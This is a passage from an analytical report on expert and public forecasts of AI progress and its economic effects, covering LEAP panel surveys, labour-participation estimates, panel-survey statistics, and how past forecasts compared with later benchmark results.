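*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* applied the same three scenarios to the US economy in much more detail. The team contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, and 147 of them (about 3%) completed the survey. The team kept the 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers who met its criteria, and added 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

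The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in US output between 2045 and 2049. "AI experts" are the company employees and policy researchers together. The last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentiles under rapid progress.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Range under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
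| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is modest given what the scenario describes. Their median of 3.5% annual growth is below the 4.06% that the US averaged between 1951 and 1973, although the population grew faster then. No group's median was near the 30% a year that some writers have discussed. Still, if growth followed the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than under their unconditional forecasts.

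The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. Others mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and computer chips. Some also worried that, if AI progressed rapidly, social unrest or an existential disaster could reduce growth.

### Ten million jobs

The study's best-known forecasts are for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The rate was 62% in February 2026. For 2050, the median economist forecast 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. According to the paper's abstract, roughly half of the fall under rapid progress would be due to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs.

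The team subtracted one conditional forecast from another. The rate falls by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one, and the team attributes the 4.2-point difference to AI. Applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, that is roughly 11 million people, which the team rounded down. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* warns in a footnote, but not in the abstract, that rapid-progress worlds probably differ from slow-progress worlds in other ways too, so the gap does not cleanly isolate the effect of AI.

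The method assumes that AI takes no one out of the labour force under slow progress, even though AI in that scenario can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs. This could make the estimate too low. The participation rate includes people who are looking for work, so a fall measures people leaving the labour force rather than jobs lost. Economists expected unemployment in 2050 to be only slightly higher under rapid progress, at 6% instead of 5%.

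For policy, the team instead asked directly about cause and effect. It told respondents to estimate the effect of each policy in isolation and to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, and that support for retraining would raise it by half a point. Nobody can score these answers, because even if Congress passes one of these policies, no one will see the same economy without it.

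### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

The team also used the scenarios to ask why long-run growth forecasts vary. It split the variance into a part due to uncertainty about which scenario will happen and a part that would remain even if the scenario were known. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so the team treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

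With two scenarios, the first part has a simple form:

Variance between scenarios = p(1 − p)d²

Here p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the gap between the expected growth rates in the two scenarios. Suppose p is 15% and d is 1.5 percentage points, close to the experts' answers. The variance between scenarios is then 0.15 × 0.85 × 1.5², or about 0.29. For economists and AI experts together, the standard deviation of growth forecasts for 2050 was 2.24 points, so the total variance was about 5.0. The choice of scenario would account for about 6% of that. The team's calculation, which uses each person's answers, gives 4.6%.

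The team concludes that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts a 2025 analysis in which Cunningham argued that the disagreement was about the technology.

The scenarios cannot fully support that conclusion for 2050, because they fix AI's abilities only up to 2030. If one economist expects AI to stall after 2030 and another expects it to overtake people in every field by 2040, their growth forecasts for 2050 will differ even under the same scenario. The method counts this disagreement about AI as one about economics. One economist in the survey wrote that AI would probably reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 whatever happened before 2030. This problem affects the 2030 result less, and the scenarios accounted for 5.4% of the variance for that year. But companies have little time to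 adopt new AI before 2030, so growth up to then is a poor guide to the long-run debate.

### The same questions on LEAP

LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the economics survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The sample was 231 experts, about 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public. The survey gave a probability for each scenario, which the disputed question from the first wave did not.

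| Median forecast | Economics study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030, all experts | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030, economists | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030, superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Growth in 2050 under rapid progress, all experts | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth in 2050 under rapid progress, economists | 3.5% | 4.0% |

The two samples disagreed more about how likely the rapid scenario was than about how it would affect the economy. The team suggests two explanations. Economists made up 57% of its experts and 23% of LEAP's, and LEAP's survey took place near the end of the team's longer one. The mix of professions cannot explain why LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that the study's economists did. Timing could explain that gap, and so could differences in how the projects recruited economists or the months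 LEAP's economists had spent answering questions about AI.

The comparison suggests that conditional forecasts may vary less between samples than forecasts of AI progress. LEAP's tenth wave offers a little more support, since its median expert forecast 5% growth for advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress, the same figure LEAP's experts gave for the US in February.

### A threefold acceleration

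In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a smaller survey about AI that speeds up AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The experts had done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting it, and one had a doctorate in computer science.

The team measured progress by effective compute, which accounts for both greater computing power and better methods. It is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using only an older model's methods. If a company doubles its computing power and also finds a method that halves the computing a task requires, effective compute grows fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start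 of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then forecast again, assuming various results from tests of AI. When they assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their forecasts.

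Another test result, a score above human level on RE-Bench (a set of research tasks that take about a day), hardly affected either group's forecasts. Many participants already expected AI to achieve this by 2027, and assuming something already expected adds little information. If a forecaster is 90% sure of a result, assuming that it happens can raise her probability of anything else by at most a ninth, for example from 20% to about 22%.

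The groups disagreed much more about how an acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained.

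Part of the gap arose because the two groups interpreted the condition differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this. Some superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent sudden changes in energy use, even with very advanced AI.

METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some group figures are fragile because answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so if those were 5% and 35%, the median would be 20% even though no one gave that answer. Even if the eight were a random sample of experts, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would miss the median for all experts about 7% of the time.

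### How far to trust very small probabilities

LEAP's larger sample makes its medians steadier, but some of the probabilities it forecasts are far smaller. The median for 2030 under slow progress was 0.08%, or one in 1,250, and few people have experience telling such a chance from one in 500. If that median had been about a tenth of a percentage point higher, at 0.2%, rapid progress would have raised the risk in 2030 fivefold, as it did for the later dates, rather than twelvefold.

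Scoring rules barely help when probabilities are this small. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is 0.3% and reports 0.08% worsens her expected score by about 0.000005. Conditional forecasts have a further problem because at most one of the scenarios will happen. If the panel decides in 2030 that progress was moderate, no one can score the forecasts for slow or rapid progress.

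The fivefold rise is also a ratio of two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose one expert's probability rises from 0.1% under slow progress to 5% under rapid progress, a second's from 1% to 2%, and a third's from 3% to 9%. The median rises fivefold, from 1% to 5%, but the individual probabilities rise fiftyfold, twofold and threefold. The institute avoided this problem when it calculated AI's share of total risk for each person, and it could calculate the rise for each person too.

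Medians also don't reflect how high the highest answers are. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 2.1%. There was a similar gap in AI Impacts' latest survey, in which respondents estimated the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. A government would want the average if it considered every expert equally likely to be right, but it would have reason to prefer the median if it suspected that a few very high answers came from confusion or a wish to raise the alarm.

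In the economics study, the median economist expected a labour force participation rate of 55% in 2050 under rapid AI progress. But pooling the economists' full ranges put the chance of a rate below 45% at about one in seven, a level that would mean tens of millions of people had left the labour force.

These choices matter because even a small probability of a huge disaster can outweigh large, likely benefits. The median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that difference would amount to 32 million expected deaths. The same panel's forecasts imply that rapid progress would take about 28 years to save that many lives from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. This comparison leaves out every other benefit and assumes that the speed of progress causes the difference between scenarios. It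 also depends heavily on the 1% and 5% figures, which are among the panel's least certain forecasts.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models. The median probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the median expert's, and the individual models' forecasts for that year ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. On the assumption that an index of AI test scores would rise faster over the next six months than the models had forecast, their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 increased by a factor of 1.42. An index is a clearer condition than a written scenario, but the models may be poor at conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions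 than on ordinary ones.

The models learned from human writing, including many earlier forecasts of the same risks, so their higher figures are not independent evidence that the experts are too optimistic. The figures do show that forecasters with much the same information can differ severalfold. The median expert's answers are good evidence that most of the panel considers an AI catastrophe by 2050 unlikely and thinks it more likely if AI progresses rapidly. These answers are too imprecise to show whether the probability is nearer 1% or 6%.

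## What changes when the same people are asked again

People who expect AI to have a large effect in one survey usually expect the same in the next. Asking the same people again can therefore reveal shifts in opinion too small to detect reliably by comparing two separate samples. The method also has drawbacks, because some participants leave, the rest may learn from taking part, and newcomers to the field never get asked.

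### How much precision a panel adds

Suppose a team asks n randomly chosen experts for a number, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. Through luck, their average will differ somewhat from the average of the whole field, with a variance of σ²/n. If the team asks n different experts a year later, the luck in the second sample adds to the luck in the first, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of that:

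Standard error with separate samples = σ√(2/n)

If the team instead returns to the same n people, what matters is how much each person's answer changes. When the answers are equally spread out both times, the variance of these changes is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. It is 0 if the first answer is no guide to the second, and close to 1 if people who start high stay high. Averaging over n people gives

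Standard error with the same people = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

If 200 experts rate AI's future importance on a ten-point scale in each of two surveys, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a correlation of 0.7 between the same person's two ratings, the standard error of the change in the average is 0.12 with separate samples and 0.066 with the same people. If the average rises by 0.20, the 95% confidence interval with separate samples runs from −0.04 to 0.44, so opinion may not have changed. With the same people it runs from 0.07 to 0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

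The table shows how the benefit depends on ρ. The last column is the number of experts each of two separate samples would need to match 200 panel members.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard error of the change | Equivalent separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 286 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 0.066 | 667 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 2,000 |

The correlation is a drawback when the team wants the field's average opinion over both rounds. Two separate samples include 400 people, while the panel includes only 200. With the same invented numbers, the standard error of that average is 0.060 for separate samples and 0.078 for the panel.

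The formulas cover only random sampling error. A constant bias does not affect the measured change. If the volunteers on a panel are always 0.3 points more enthusiastic than the experts who declined to join, both averages will be 0.3 too high and the difference between them will still be right. The measured change will be wrong if the volunteers change their minds at a different rate from the experts who declined.

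### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP's designers planned to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year, and they began slightly early. In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025. It asked panelists how high AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society.

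Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, as a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Murphy and colleagues give the video recorder as an example of a lower level, the "technology of the year".

Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels. A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. For example, someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an expected level of 8.1. The institute compared the answers of people who completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

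| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level would raise an expert's expected level by 0.20. The average treats every step as the same size, which is debatable, since the gap between credit cards and electricity may be much smaller than the gap between agriculture and the rise of humans.

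The average rises among experts and superforecasters are both probably more than chance. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for them, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. A bell curve with those proportions has a standard deviation of about 0.9. LEAP has only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 participants were experts. That puts the standard error of the experts' average change at about 0.06, roughly a third of their 0.20 rise. The superforecasters' standard error is about twice as large because there are fewer of them, but their average rise was also about twice as large.

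Over the same nine months of AI news, about a quarter of participants changed their answers by more than a point, and for every four who moved up that far, about three moved down. Two separate surveys could have found the same averages, but they could not have shown whether experts moved in opposite directions or all became slightly more impressed with AI.

Some of this movement is probably noise. Few people who divide 100% among several levels will write down the same numbers nine months later, even if their opinion hasn't changed. Noise also tends to make unusually high or low first answers move towards the middle, so a fall among the most enthusiastic panelists would not prove that they had become less enthusiastic. The institute could measure the noise by repeating a question after a week or two, before much has happened to change anyone's mind.

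The institute also looked at which level each person rated most likely. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

These shifts look more dramatic than the changes in the averages, partly because a tiny revision can change an expert's favourite level. For example, an expert who gave one level 34% and another 33% might swap the two. At least 15% of experts must have changed their favourite, but the net figures are also consistent with all of them having done so. Some of those who moved to "century" may have come down from "millennium". Settling this would require a table of how many people moved from each level to each other level, which can only come from a panel.

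Among all respondents to each wave, including those who could not be matched across waves, the average expert's probability that AI would reach at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%, and the probability of at least level 9 rose from 32% to 35%. The offsetting drop was mostly in the probability that AI will matter about as much as credit cards or less.

The technology scale appears to be the only question LEAP has repeated so far. The Forecasting Research Institute did not present any question as a repeat in the ninth wave or in its report on the tenth, which closed on 7 July 2026. Some other questions look like repeats but are not. For example, the 23% for "rapid progress" in 2025 was an average forecast of votes and the 20% in February 2026 was a median probability, so the fall does not show whether anyone changed their mind. Murphy and colleagues mention the Millennium Prize question as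 one they might repeat after a year.

More rounds would also let researchers test how well panelists respond to evidence, which two rounds are too few to show. A careful forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to raise her forecast later, she already has a reason to raise it now. If the panel's forecasts keep rising from round to round, its members are probably reacting too slowly.

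### Matched respondents before LEAP

Murphy and colleagues know of only two earlier attempts to match AI experts' answers across surveys, and both resurveyed people from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The first was the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 49 matched people predicted HLMI 14 years later than they had in 2016, a change that was not statistically significant. Zhang's team could also match 41 people on forecasts of narrower milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel, but each person had answered questions about only a few of them.

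The formulas above help explain why the result was inconclusive. If ρ was about 0.7, a panel of 49 matched people would measure a change about as precisely as two separate samples of 163 people each. The full samples that the team compared in 2016 and 2019 were larger than that, so the panel, despite its better design, may have been less precise than the full-sample comparison.

The 49 people who replied were also atypical, with a 50% date of 2062 in 2016, compared with 2058 for everyone who answered that year. Comparing the full 2016 group with those who answered again in 2019 would have shown a shift of 18 years instead of 14, and the extra four years would have come from the difference between the two groups rather than from people changing their minds.

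One possible reason is that people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. Of the people who replied in 2019, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This difference was statistically significant on its own, but not when the team considered several traits together. In the fresh 2019 sample, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about half the time expected by those who had studied in North America.

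AI Impacts cautions that much of Zhang and colleagues' data is hard to compare with its own because they changed many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. This objection does not apply to the 49 respondents who saw the 2016 wording again. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on AI Impacts' 2022 survey, agreed in the comments on the online forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that their answers were comparable.

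In 2022, AI Impacts made the second attempt to survey the same people again. Its surveys assign questions at random, so a new draw would have given about half of the returning participants the other form of the HLMI question, which produces very different dates. AI Impacts avoided this problem by giving them their old questions, but it has not published results for the matched group, so the exercise adds no evidence so far.

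Zhang and colleagues recommended following a larger group for longer than three years, partly to learn whether experts' forecasts shift before a major advance or only after it. A survey every few years is poorly suited to this because many advances can happen between rounds. A monthly panel could do much better if it repeats its questions often enough.

### People who stop answering

According to Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure does not fit the panel's other published counts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 277 experts answered the second wave. A 23% fall would mean that about 360 had answered the first, but only 339 answered any of the first three waves, so the fall was at most 18%.

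The published percentages probably describe all participants, including the public. A footnote by Murphy and colleagues gives how much each group shrank between the second and third waves. Together with the second-wave counts, these figures imply a loss of 14 experts (5%) and of 4% of all participants. Seven of the 14 experts were policy researchers and only one was an economist.

The table lists the counts together. The third-wave counts come from the same calculation, and the early 2026 counts come from the economics survey that LEAP's members answered in February and March.

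| Wave | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (summer 2025) | At most 339 | At most 60 | At most about 1,400 |
| Second (August–September 2025) | 277 | 58 | 1,022 |
| Third (autumn 2025) | About 263 | About 56 | About 983 |
| Economics survey (February–March 2026) | 231 | About 55 | 706 |

Between the second wave and the economics survey, the number of experts fell by 17% and public participants by 31%, while almost all the superforecasters stayed. These falls may overstate permanent losses, because some people could have skipped a month and returned later.

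Attrition can change a panel's average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in a panel of 100 experts, 80 have an average expected level of 8.0 and 20 sceptics have an average of 7.0. The overall average is 7.8, and it rises to 8.0 if all the sceptics leave. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes this error because it excludes the sceptics from both averages. However, it cannot show how the sceptics' opinions have changed since they left.

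The experts who dropped out are unlikely to reverse the result for the technology scale. At least 60% of those who answered in summer 2025 answered again in spring 2026, and their expected level rose by 0.20. To cancel that rise, the other 40% would have had to lower theirs by about 0.3 on average, which is a larger change than the rise itself. That is possible if they left because they were losing interest in AI.

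Survey teams usually try to limit attrition with payments, reminders and short questionnaires. They can also give extra weight to remaining members who resemble those who left. LEAP pays experts for each survey they complete and weights their answers to match its original list of invitees. Murphy and colleagues have also promised to monitor attrition, to keep the sample large enough and to check whether it is biasing the results. A simple start would be to publish the first-wave answers of those who stayed alongside the first-wave answers of those who left.

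### Practice and other people's forecasts

Taking part in a panel can itself change people's answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone who forecasts AI progress every month may start following AI news more closely or become more comfortable giving percentiles. Some of the change between two waves may therefore come from practice rather than from events in AI.

A team can detect conditioning by putting the same questions to the panel and, at the same time, to new people recruited in the same way. The separate economics study is the closest thing to such a test for LEAP, but its recruitment and timing differed from the panel's, so it cannot show how much practice matters.

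LEAP's members can also learn from one another's forecasts once the institute publishes the results. It published the first wave's results in November 2025, five months before it repeated the technology question, so panelists could already have read that the median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century".

The repeat answers are consistent with some people moving towards the group. More experts chose "technology of the century" as their favourite level, and the gap between the average superforecaster and the average expert fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters' new average, 7.89, is almost exactly the experts' old one. But new evidence about AI could have produced the same pattern, and imitation within the group does not readily explain why the experts' average rose. The institute could separate the two explanations in future by withholding a question's results from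 a random half of the panel until everyone has answered it again.

Imitation would also reduce the value of having many forecasters. An average is accurate partly because different people's errors cancel out, and they cancel less when people make the same errors. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two panelists, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With 200 panelists and an r of only 0.05, the average is about as accurate as the average of 18 people whose errors are unrelated. Even a panel of thousands would do no better than 20 such people. Murphy and colleagues warn that giving everyone the same background information makes forecasts less independent and could create an echo chamber.

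Other projects encourage people to learn from each other. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), an article on an Australian industry news site, reports that MIT researchers used this method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Changes between those rounds mainly reflect what the experts learned from each other, because little else had time to change.

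LEAP's members do not work in teams or debate their forecasts, partly because debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament generally failed to resolve disagreements. The institute plans to study whether telling members how accurate they have been improves their later forecasts.

### Members age while the field changes

The team drew up LEAP's lists of experts in 2025 and intends to run the panel for at least three years. Those lists will not include a student who becomes a leading researcher in 2027 or the staff of companies founded after the team compiled them. A survey that invites recent authors each time, such as AI Impacts', reaches many of these people automatically.

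Suppose a field has 1,000 experts with an average expected level of 7.9. Three years later, 700 of them still work in it, and each has raised their expected level by 0.2. If those 700 also started with an average of 7.9, they now average 8.1. Another 500 experts, with an average of 8.5, have joined the field. A panel of the original experts would correctly report a rise of 0.2 among its members, but the average across the field would have risen by almost 0.4, to 8.27.

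The usual remedy is a refreshment sample, a group of new members recruited under the same rules with an updated list. Some surveys do this continuously and retire older members as they go, which is called a rotating panel. Replacing people costs some precision. If m is the share of the panel that stays, the standard error of the change in the average becomes

σ√(2(1 − mρ)/n).

With the earlier invented numbers, replacing a third of the panel would raise the standard error from 0.066 to 0.088, still well below the 0.12 for two separate samples. The team could also test for conditioning by comparing the newcomers' first answers with answers from members who had years of practice.

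Murphy and colleagues' stated plans do not include a refreshment sample. The rules for the panel's vote on AI progress in December 2030 allow for a new panel, but only to settle that question. LEAP's monthly forecasts will depend increasingly on people who qualified as experts in 2025.

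## How earlier forecasts have turned out

LEAP is too new to have much of a record, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored part of an earlier exercise it ran, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which took place from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, and they made forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

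### The 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI later achieved. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

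| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

How bad this record is depends on how independent the four results were, since even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen. If they were fully independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models. If they were as closely correlated as the figures allow, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters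 and 8.6% for the experts. The experts' implied probability for all four was therefore about 65 times the superforecasters' if the results were independent, and nearly four times if they were as correlated as possible.

Forecasting specialists disagree about why the forecasts were wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, some regard the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error, which need not happen again. Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method suits AI badly. Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little for the present case, whereas people who trusted the trend in computing power did better. The tournament results cannot settle this because they cover only one period of rapid progress.

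Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made them less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on green technology, where both groups expected too much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

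Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favoured such rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results support LEAP's practice of reporting medians, but they also suggest comparing each median with a simple trend line.

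The institute also looked for a link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, because a link would help show whose warnings or reassurances deserve more trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weak link. The accuracy score also combines forecasts about AI with ones about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. People who were right about AI might still hold different views of AI risk, but four closely related results are too few to identify them reliably.

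The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

The institute does not appear to have published an accuracy report on LEAP itself, although the first forecast dates for its questions on working hours and FrontierMath were around the end of 2025. Outsiders can compare some of the panel's forecasts with later results. The table gives the median expert's answers.

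| Question | Forecast | Latest comparable result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Certain to be too low |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% | Already reached |
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 | Open |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Open, nearly reached |
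| First 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours | 2030 | The same | Open |

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on problems from programming contests. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, and because the forecasts are for the best score, later results can only raise the final figure. A quarter of superforecasters had expected more than the median expert did, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

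The experts' forecast was too low, but the hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the combined total by two. With so few problems, a model that solves a third of them could have a true success rate between about 15% and 58%. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

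The FrontierMath forecast is harder to judge. A rise from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to 75% at the end of 2030 would mean about seven points a year. Scores have risen far faster on Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems, where the best score was about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should do well on the easier ones, so 75% by 2030 looks much too low.

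LEAP's own rules could still produce a different answer. Astra's score is on a corrected version of Tier 4, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The panel's criteria call for the original set, a rule meant to keep the question stable. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect solver would score only 58% on the original set, and AI could never reach the panel's 75%. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but using the original set could still reward forecasters who underestimated AI.

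METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

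Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon had recently been doubling every 4.2 months, which would have brought it to about six hours by the end of the year. The experts' other answer implies a much sharper slowdown, since going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling roughly every three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they suggest that the panel expected growth to slow very soon. The question for 2026 could still end close to the experts' forecast if METR publishes no reliable figure for a newer model, since its current tasks are too short to measure the best systems well.

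The Millennium Prize question is a clearer example of how a forecasting question can resolve "no" even after the event has happened. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the prize problems by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, a forecast Astral Codex Ten lists among forecasters' recent failures. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Even if the proof is correct, LEAP's question could still resolve "no" for 2027 if it depends on the award, because the prize has a two-year wait.

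### A yearly survey open to anyone

Another group of forecasters did much better on benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs an open survey on the year ahead, now with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the first round ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents.

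These forecasters were not a sample of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2047.

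| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
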